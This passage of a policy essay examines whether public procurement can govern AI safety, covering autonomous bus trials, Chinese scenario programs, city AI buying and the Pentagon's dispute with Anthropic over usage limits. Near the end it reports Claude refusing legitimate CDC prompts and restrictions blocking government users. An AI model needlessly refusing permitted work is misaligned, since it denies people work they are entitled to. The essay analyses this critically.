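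The suppliers failed to meet some of the hardest requirements. None achieved fully autonomous overtaking in mixed traffic. Staff monitored the buses from a control room at each site, but the suppliers left difficult decisions in traffic to the safety drivers on board. Two consortia had shown in the prototype stage that automatic obstacle avoidance was technically possible, but they chose not to use it on the road. Forum Virium Helsinki calls this understandable, since the suppliers were responsible for operating safely, and concludes that the technology needed more research before commercial use.

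The suppliers were probably right to be cautious, but as a result the trials tested buses with a trained person on board. They could not show whether a bus is safe when the only person who can help is in a control room, which was what the buyers most needed to know.

Even a crash-free record would have been weak evidence that the buses were safe. A standard statistical rule divides three by the distance driven without a crash to get the highest crash rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For 13,675 km, that rate is about one crash every 4,600 km, or about three a year for someone who drives 15,000 km a year. The trials were much better suited to finding what the buses could not do, and they found many such limitations.

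When the project ended, the cities had planned further work but had not ordered regular bus fleets. Automotive Industries reported follow-up projects planned in Helmond, Lamia and Helsinki, and an extension of the Tallinn trial by AuVe Tech, one of the Estonian suppliers. Helmond was working towards a permanent service. These plans belonged to a follow-up called Phase X, because the project itself did not cover commercialization. Connected Automated Driving's *The FABULOS project is finalised* (2021) reports that both the law and the technology had to improve first, and that it was still unclear how much cities needed such a service.

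Sensible 4 filed for bankruptcy in July 2023 after failing to raise more money, before it could benefit from a larger market (Osborne, 2023, *Sensible 4 files for bankruptcy after funding bid falters*). Leaving the intellectual property with suppliers saves buyers money, but much of the knowledge they paid for then belongs to young companies that may fail. A city's right to use the software is worth little if nobody maintains it.

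FABULOS probably saved the cities from buying fleets that could not do what they wanted, at a cost of a few million euros, mostly from the EU. It also produced functional specifications that other buyers can reuse. In Britain, Transport for West Midlands has since taken a similar approach with its *Automated Public Transport Service Specification* (2025), a draft template that an authority can fill in with its own values before inviting bids for a self-driving service. It warned that the template might need significant revision because the government had not yet published its guidance on permits. Buyers who set requirements early may have to do so before the regulator has decided what the law will require.

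### Scenario opening in China

China's "scenario opening" relies less on research contracts than on giving AI developers access to real problems and settings. Six ministries set out this approach in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022). They encourage local governments, leading companies and industry associations to collect problems that AI might solve and regularly publish lists of them. A city might list traffic management, a port might list container transport, and a hospital might list medical image analysis. The ministries also mention large public events, such as the Asian Games and the National Games, as opportunities to test and validate products.

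Companies can find these openings at conferences, on online platforms or through specialized matchmaking organizations. In a "winner-takes-all open competition", as the English translation calls it, the government announces a breakthrough it wants and anyone can compete for a cash award. Governments can also arrange joint projects or promote a solution that has worked elsewhere.

A successful company gets a customer or a place to test its product, and sometimes other support. The ministries want local governments to make computing power cheaper, for instance with vouchers, and to open up data and training platforms. They ask banks and investors to finance these projects, and large companies to bring successful products into their supply chains. They describe this as a shift from providing policies and projects to "providing opportunities".

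Only one of the document's 18 numbered points, the one on data, contains anything like a safety condition. In two sentences, the ministries ask for data security and for the protection of personal information, trade secrets and important industry data. The other 17 points set goals for adoption, suggest uses, or organize people and resources to meet those goals. One of them has the word "safe" in its title, but it only lists promising uses in cities, health care, education and elsewhere. The ministries also say that regulatory standards and innovation should support each other, but they specify no standards. The document doesn't set maximum failure rates, conditions for stopping a trial or a duty to report incidents.

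Data security matters, but it is separate from whether a system works. A program that analyses medical images could protect every patient's data and still miss tumours. The 2022 policy itself does not make access to a scenario depend on safe performance, although hosts can add their own conditions and other laws still apply, such as those requiring permits for driverless cars.

The General Office of China's State Council issued the November 2025 guideline, which covers new technology in general. Xinhua describes its aim as "large-scale application". Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, classifies the measure as state aid in *China* (2025). At a briefing on the guideline, officials said China would revise outdated regulations to make it easier for companies to innovate, according to CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international service. This could help safety if a trial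 shows that an old rule does not suit a new product. But officials could also remove a protection because it slows adoption. Which of these happens depends on who examines the trial results.

Officials are also under pressure to increase the use of AI. The "AI Plus" policy, set out in the State Council of China's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), calls for faster adoption in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. A city that opens its hospitals to AI companies helps meet that goal. If it ends a trial because of a safety fault, it may appear to be falling behind, even though finding such faults is one of the best reasons to hold a trial.

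### How precisely to specify

FABULOS and the Chinese scenario lists both start with a problem that a public body has chosen. Evidence from the US Air Force suggests that choosing too narrowly can be a mistake. The Air Force has a program that pays small businesses for research, and traditionally it told them what technology it wanted. One request, quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the program added "Open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use, and kept the older "Conventional" ones.

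The reformers worried that the military was missing the best technology. The researchers who later evaluated the reform wrote in a Cato Institute brief that a small group of specialist companies dominated defence research, and that the defence sector had become less innovative relative to the rest of the economy since the early 1990s. A very specific request may appeal mainly to companies that already know the military and sell to few other customers.

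*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of the awards using a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below the line for an award in the same competition. Suppose the line is at 70 points. A company with 71 and one with 69 are probably about equally good, so if the first does much better afterwards, the award is a likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because stronger companies are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway. The two kinds of competition ran at the same time, so a change in the economy or the defence budget could not easily explain a difference between them.

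Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but made companies more likely to remain tied to the program. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness had an effect of its own, beyond any tendency to attract better companies.

The finding suggests that a long safety specification can be risky for a public buyer. If the requirements are so particular that only specialist contractors apply, the buyer may get a product that nobody else wants, and no other customer would benefit from any safety improvement. In the model of the vendor's decision, S (the profit from other sales) would be close to zero.

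However, the study does not show that precise safety requirements are harmful. It compares competitions that differed in who chose the technology, and it measures innovation and adoption, neither of which shows whether a product is safe. A buyer could let companies choose what to invent, which a Conventional request does not, and still hold anything they proposed to strict performance limits, such as a maximum number of collisions per million kilometres.

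This combination is hard to put into practice because officials cannot write a detailed test for a product nobody has proposed yet. Staged development offers a way around this. Buyers could first ask only for ideas and how each might cause harm, then write the specific tests before paying for prototypes. The companies would have to know from the start that the tests were coming. Someone else would have to write them, because a supplier that helps to define a safe bus will naturally describe the bus it makes.

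The Air Force study also has a weakness, because one of its researchers, Jason Rathje, was helping to evaluate his own organization's reform. He was affiliated with the US Air Force, according to the cover of the 2021 version by Howell and colleagues. The study compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an award, which reduces the room for bias relative to a survey of participants.

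### When the promoter is also the judge

The same problem arises in trials, where it is often more serious. Officials who have announced a trial, raised money for it and invited the minister want it to succeed. In FABULOS, Forum Virium Helsinki managed the publicity as well as the contracts, evaluations and payments. The buyers had promoted the project themselves, and after each trial they assessed the results with their technical partner, Metropolia University of Applied Sciences, in a joint team of seven people.

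They still published the failure to overtake and the reliance on safety drivers, both of which cast doubt on the project's main idea. They had fixed the nine functional requirements in advance, so it would have been hard to pretend that overtaking had never mattered. Their optimism shows more in how they interpreted the results. Forum Virium Helsinki wrote that speeds of 30 km/h showed that the supplier and the road authority "fully trusts the technology", although a safety driver was on board to take over. It also thought the buses were mature enough to join public transport systems "in the near future".

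Requiring a separate permit from a regulator provides some protection. The companies that ran the Helsinki trial had to get theirs from Traficom, the national transport agency, whatever the buyers thought of the bus. But a promoter can also put pressure on the regulator. Connected Automated Driving reported that the project's coordinator, Renske Martijnse-Hartikka, said at the end that "we had to push the national regulatory bodies to enable the testing". This may have been necessary, since rules written for buses with drivers can block a reasonable trial, but it also means that the most insistent pressure on the regulator came from people who wanted the trial approved.

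Chinese local governments face a similar conflict. Under the 2022 opinions, they publish the scenarios, host the showcase events and publicize companies' achievements. A city that advertises a successful trial to attract investors will find it awkward to publish a list of the system's failures, and the opinions do not require anyone else to publish one.

Buyers can reduce the conflict by committing to conditions before a trial starts. Singapore's Land Transport Authority did this when it invited bids for a pilot of six self-driving buses, according to Bus-News' *Singapore LTA Issues RFP for Autonomous Bus Pilot*. A safety operator must stay on each bus until the contractor has shown at least six months of reliable operation, after which supervision can move to a control room. FABULOS, by contrast, asked for driverless buses from the start of its street trials and left suppliers to decide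 what they could safely attempt. The Singapore authority still buys the buses, monitors them and decides whether they have been reliable, so outsiders can check its judgement only if it publishes what counts as a failure and how many failures occurred.

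## The case that contracts are a weak substitute for regulation

Government contracts for AI can create the same conflict of interest as Singapore's bus trial. Critics of public purchasing cite this and other weaknesses to argue that legislatures and regulators should set safety rules, and that a buyer's contract is a poor substitute.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argues that contracts are a weak substitute for regulation in Britain, where policy leaves public bodies to regulate AI largely through the terms on which they buy it. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he calls this approach a "regulatory hallucination", after the plausible but false answers that AI systems give.

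*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that when governments buy software, they also buy policy decisions without noticing. A program that flags possible child abuse, for example, has to trade false alarms against missed cases. An American agency that made this choice by regulation would normally have to consult the public and give its reasons, but if it buys a finished program, the vendor may already have made the choice.

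### A contract binds only those who sign it

A safety regulation for chatbots could cover every company that sells one, while a contract covers only one vendor's sales to one customer, and that vendor may not have made the underlying model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, points out that many agencies get a model inside another contractor's product. A separate commercial agreement between that contractor and the developer may then govern how the model is used, and the agency has no direct claim on the developer (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

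An agency can partly solve this with a flow-down, a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has a 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, contractors have reason to pass on obligations, because they can be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if a supplier's failure makes something they certified to the government untrue.

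Flow-down clauses still apply only to government work. In *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021), Ben Dor and Coglianese expect some spillover to private customers. In *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), they cite data encryption and energy-efficient buildings as precedents.

Tillipman adds the example of Section 508, a law requiring federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, other large customers began asking for the same documents, and companies found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal version. Section 508 shows that purchasing can spread a rule through a market, but because Congress wrote the rule, the example is weak evidence for letting each buyer write its own.

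### The people affected cannot enforce it

Suppose a city's benefits software wrongly stops a family's payments, and its error rate exceeds the limit in the contract. The city can demand a fix or cut the price. The family usually cannot sue under the contract because they did not sign it, so the limit protects them only if the city enforces it.

The family would have had little say before the purchase either. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, American law generally allows only losing bidders to challenge a contract award. It also exempts federal contracts from the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments.

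Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that an offender would commit another crime. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly because of how it might treat gender. The case reached the state supreme court, but no court established how the program used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about this, and concluded that officials had left the decision to the vendor.

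Other governments seem to know just as little about what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

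Ben Dor and Coglianese think better contracts would help. In The Regulatory Review, they recommend that vendors waive some trade-secret protection so that officials can check a system for errors and bias. People affected by the system could then learn at least what information it analyses and what results it produces.

Mulligan and Bamberger describe how Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly on the basis of scores from a private firm's algorithm. The firm refused to disclose its method, and a federal court accepted its claim to secrecy. But the court also found enough evidence for a trial on whether the district had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The district settled in 2017 and agreed to stop dismissing teachers primarily because of their scores.

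The Houston teachers therefore had a remedy, but it came from the Constitution and applied to the school district. A waiver in the contract would have made their scores easier to check, but they would still have needed a separate legal right to do anything about an error.

### The buyer is also the user

A public buyer must control its own agency as well as the vendor, which Sanchez-Graells calls "two-sided gatekeeping". Unlike a separate regulator, an office that wants software to clear its own backlog must impose conditions on itself that could delay the software or make it more expensive.

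Some of the best evidence on how buyers behave comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most of the employees worked in information technology or innovation, and a few worked in purchasing. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

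Cost was central to these employees' decisions, and several described turning down an AI system because it was too expensive. IT staff usually reviewed security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. They did not typically check whether a system could do its job, or whether its training data resembled conditions in the city. Reviewers of conventional software generally assume that the program follows the rules its programmers gave it, but a machine-learning system can run exactly as designed and still be wrong. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

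David Rubenstein, a professor at Washburn University, thinks procurement law can change these incentives. In *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, he proposes requiring agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to consider those risks when they invite bids and award contracts. Agencies could then compare vendors' risks, and vendors would have a reason to compete on ethics as well as price.

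Procurement standards would work best if someone outside the office that wants the system could block the purchase. One of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied required an AI review. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about a model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

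### Staff cannot judge the answers

Even a reviewer with a veto has to understand the vendor's claims. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their models' R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for, but did not know what value was good enough. Vendors calculated such figures on their own data, so staff could not easily compare them. Some vendors would not say how accuracy differed between demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data.

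Sanchez-Graells argues that industry influence over standards and testing undermines even a precise contract. Public buyers rely on industry-led standards, while vendors have the upper hand in setting benchmarks and control the self-assessments that follow. A vendor could agree to an error limit that looks strict because it already knows its product will pass.

Buyers can set some requirements without understanding the model. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring that staff can override every AI recommendation in a case-handling system, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. An ordinary caseworker could test these features before the agency accepts the product. But the ability to override recommendations does not make them accurate, and the proposal has not yet been tried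 in a real purchase.

Cities can also run their own evaluations. Staff in one city developed their own measures of whether its gunshot-detection system still worked after the vendor provided neither results nor guidance. Few agencies could do this for everything they buy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts was about $1 million, which leaves little money for a specialist to test each system.

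Governments could share the work. By March 2024 the city of San José had brought together more than 150 local, county and state agencies in the GovAI Coalition, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. The coalition publishes a form on which vendors describe their training data, testing and performance. It also has standard contract terms that require an incident response plan and let governments monitor and audit the system. In *The Power of the Collective Purse*, Sharma and Adler (2024) argue that local governments too weak to bargain with vendors alone can do so together.

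A shared form does not specify what error rate a city should accept. Several employees wanted clear thresholds, but reformers have deliberately let each city set them according to its tolerance for risk. Mulligan and Bamberger want central teams of government technologists to supply the missing expertise. If such a team set minimum standards that every agency had to follow, it would do much of a regulator's job for public-sector AI. The main remaining disagreement between the two sides would be whether the rules should also cover private sales.

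### AI that arrives without a tender

A better contract is useful only if the city gets to negotiate one. Johnson and colleagues found several ways in which AI reaches city employees without competitive bidding or a new contract:

| Route | How the AI arrives | What the city typically misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a government purchasing card, below a spending limit | Competing bids and negotiated terms |
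| Free tool | An employee signs up for an online service | Any alternative to the vendor's standard terms |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides a system | A payment it could withhold |
| Piggyback contract | The city adopts terms that another government negotiated | The chance to add its own AI terms |
| Software update | A vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses | A decision about whether to acquire AI at all |

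Cities set spending limits to focus on their riskiest purchases, using price as a rough measure of risk, but price is a bad measure of risk for AI. One city ran a generative-AI pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have disclosed residents' information to the vendor, which could have used it to improve its models. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive-policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

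Updates pose a different problem because the city may already depend on the product. Employees described struggling to switch off new AI features in essential office software. One city, however, stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI enters city government by routes like these. Their interviews are good evidence that the routes exist and that staff often cannot see what colleagues have acquired. But the researchers did not count purchases, so "most" is an impression. They recruited cities through professional contacts, which left too many large cities in the sample, and did not interview vendors or residents. Small cities, whose staff felt less prepared, may well have even less control.

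Defenders of procurement could reply that cities can close many of these gaps. Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which can cover free and cheap tools. One city sends "anything involving a company or vendor", including donations, through a central review. Another built its AI review into an online purchasing system that staff had used for years, and an analyst there was fairly confident that it would catch new AI systems.

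These reviews let a city refuse a tool but give it little power to improve one. The developer of a free chatbot has little reason to negotiate with a single city. In this case, a rule about what city employees may use protects residents, and the city can adopt it without the vendor's agreement.

### Acting while legislation is stalled

The most practical defence of contracts is that governments can use them now. The Federation of American Scientists says contract language is relatively easy to adopt and politically viable because it requires no new AI law. Ben Dor and Coglianese call procurement a form of "soft law", which promotes good conduct without a general legal mandate. Agencies can also adapt contract terms to each use and revise them as the technology changes, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a statute.

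Officials can drop such requirements just as easily. While Johnson and colleagues were conducting their interviews, the Biden administration introduced governance requirements for federal agencies' use of AI, and the Trump administration later revoked them. Tillipman also objects that the parties to a contract can rewrite important terms without public deliberation. In March 2026, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive announced new surveillance terms for the company's Pentagon agreement in a social media post.

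Some of the city employees were tired of negotiating for the basics. They thought consumer-protection or privacy law should require a vendor to disclose how it will use residents' data before it can sell to anyone. A city that has to buy software this year gains nothing by waiting for such a law, so it should ask for the best terms it can get. That justifies contracts only as a stopgap, and Rubenstein himself concedes that procurement law will not solve the problem alone.

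The critics' alternatives are narrower than their criticism might suggest, because they would not directly require a private hospital or bank to use a safer system. Sanchez-Graells's *External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption* proposes a regulator to oversee how public bodies adopt technology, with mandatory requirements for both the public bodies and their vendors. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to justify the policy choices built into a system, publish impact assessments, and use designs that let people see and contest its assumptions. Both proposals address the conflict of interest and the lack of public input.

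### The June 2026 access framework

In the United States, the federal government has begun to influence when companies release their most capable models to anyone. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models", those whose capabilities exceed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Tillipman. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom they help choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

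Within weeks there was reason to doubt that the system was voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and it was still secret in mid-October.

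Adam Conner, who wrote both pieces, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The label fits Anthropic's case because the government stopped the company from offering a product to the public, which no buyer can do by withholding payment. It is less certain that the label fits OpenAI's. Conner's view that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is plausible, but Tillipman notes that developers also want to help write the framework's terms and win more government business.

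The new system avoids some of the weaknesses of contracts. It applies when a developer releases a model, so it can cover free products. It can also draw on specialist testers such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026.

It does little about the other weaknesses. The public cannot see the threshold, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments while they implemented the order. The framework also focuses mainly on whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, so it would probably not have caught the illegal advice from New York's MyCity chatbot.

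Procurement could still make the framework binding. Tillipman expects that agencies may first give bidders credit for taking part and later refuse to buy from companies that do not. FedRAMP, the federal system for approving cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance from the White House budget office and quickly became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. Standards for cars the government bought also became the basis for general regulation, so a purchasing requirement can lead to a law as well as substitute for one.

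But FedRAMP had a public baseline, and a classified threshold would be much harder for vendors or courts to question. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors, and that the NSA supply threat details in a confidential annex. Developers would then know what standard they had to meet without seeing the test questions.

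## The case that a powerful buyer may ask for less safety

Tillipman's common testing method would help an agency that wants safer AI. But some agencies mainly want a system that does whatever they ask. A buyer powerful enough to get a vendor to add a safeguard can also get one removed, since the vendor makes much the same calculation in both cases.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the government blacklisted it, and the two sides were still in court in November. Officials had serious reasons for the demand, some of them about safety.

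### Three meanings of safety

People who argue about AI contracts use "safety" to mean at least three things. The first is limits on use, such as a ban on using a system to track the whole population. The second is reliability in use, which means that the system does its permitted job correctly and keeps doing so. The third is protection of the buyer's data, which means that neither the vendor nor an outsider can read, keep or exploit what the agency puts into the system.

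A system can be safe in one of these ways and dangerous in another. A surveillance program that always identifies the right person and never leaks a record is reliable and secure, but a government could still use it to persecute its opponents. New York's MyCity chatbot could have had strict rules against misuse and still told employers they could take workers' tips.

A government has reason to want reliability and data protection because it suffers when they are missing. But limits on use restrict the government itself, so they are the kind of safety a powerful buyer is most likely to bargain away.

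### The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

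Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

These two limits were terms of the agreement that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The department could probably have broken the agreement without Anthropic finding out.

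In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a February statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

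The limit on weapons therefore rests largely on a claim about reliability, which the department could test and a better model might eventually refute. The limit on surveillance rests mostly on a view about what a government should be allowed to do, so it would apply even to a perfect model. Anthropic knows more than almost anyone about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

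### From negotiation to blacklisting

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised similar concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language.

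Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

Amodei refused on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

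Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of a contract. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. In the model of the vendor's decision, the government was threatening S, the profit from other customers, as well as V, the value of its own contract, whereas an ordinary buyer can threaten only V.

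Anthropic held out, so such pressure does not always work. But its competitors could see what they might lose by refusing. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines that risk more broadly, and companies can challenge decisions under it only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

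In California, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The department's only written justification was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. By the time Lin ruled, the department had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

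The remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memo had based this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair hearing and misused section 3252.

The government's conduct made its fears hard to believe. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

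Lin's order permanently blocks the punitive measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

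On September 25 the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

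Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which would not include a company openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The judges disagreed more directly about motive. Lin thought the department would not have taken these measures over the contract terms alone, whereas Katsas thought it had acted because of those terms.

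On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

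By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's systems, while Lin's order blocks the ban across the rest of the government.

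### The case for "any lawful use"

Officials have a good argument that they, not vendors, should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a defense secretary or cut the department's budget, but neither can dismiss a software company's chief executive. In a brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly, leaving the balancing of risks to the president and the defense secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

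This argument does not depend on what one thinks of Anthropic's two limits. If another vendor's owners opposed defending a particular ally and barred the military from using their software to do so, many of Anthropic's supporters would object, even though the vendor would be using the same power as Anthropic. The department would also have to track a different set of rules for every product, including models inside other contractors' systems.

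The argument is weaker where the law is out of date or where officials interpret it themselves. "Any lawful use" leaves a limit in place, but the government is usually the first to judge what that limit is, often in secret. Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the limits itself. The Cato Institute, discussing the case, suggests considering limits on federal law enforcement's use of technologies that enable new kinds of surveillance. Such limits would bind every agency regardless of its vendor, and elected representatives would have chosen them.

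In the meantime, a vendor's ability to walk away is a crude check, because the department can still get what it wants from another vendor, as Hegseth pointed out. The check largely disappears if the government can also punish a vendor for walking away.

Officials also argue that a tool that refuses requests in an emergency is a hazard. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but a few days' delay would matter during a fast-moving outbreak. Stanciuc reports that the D.C. Circuit noted more than one occasion when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

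The military has even less time, since an officer tracking an incoming missile cannot wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

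Officials are right to treat needless refusals as a safety problem. A model that refuses to answer an epidemiologist's legitimate question has failed, much as if it had given a wrong answer. But demanding "all lawful uses" was a poor way to fix this problem. The CDC's trouble came from the commercial model. The two disputed limits were contract terms that could not make Claude Gov refuse anything, so deleting them would not have reduced refusals. The department could instead have collected 1,000 legitimate but sensitive requests and rejected any model that refused more than two of them.

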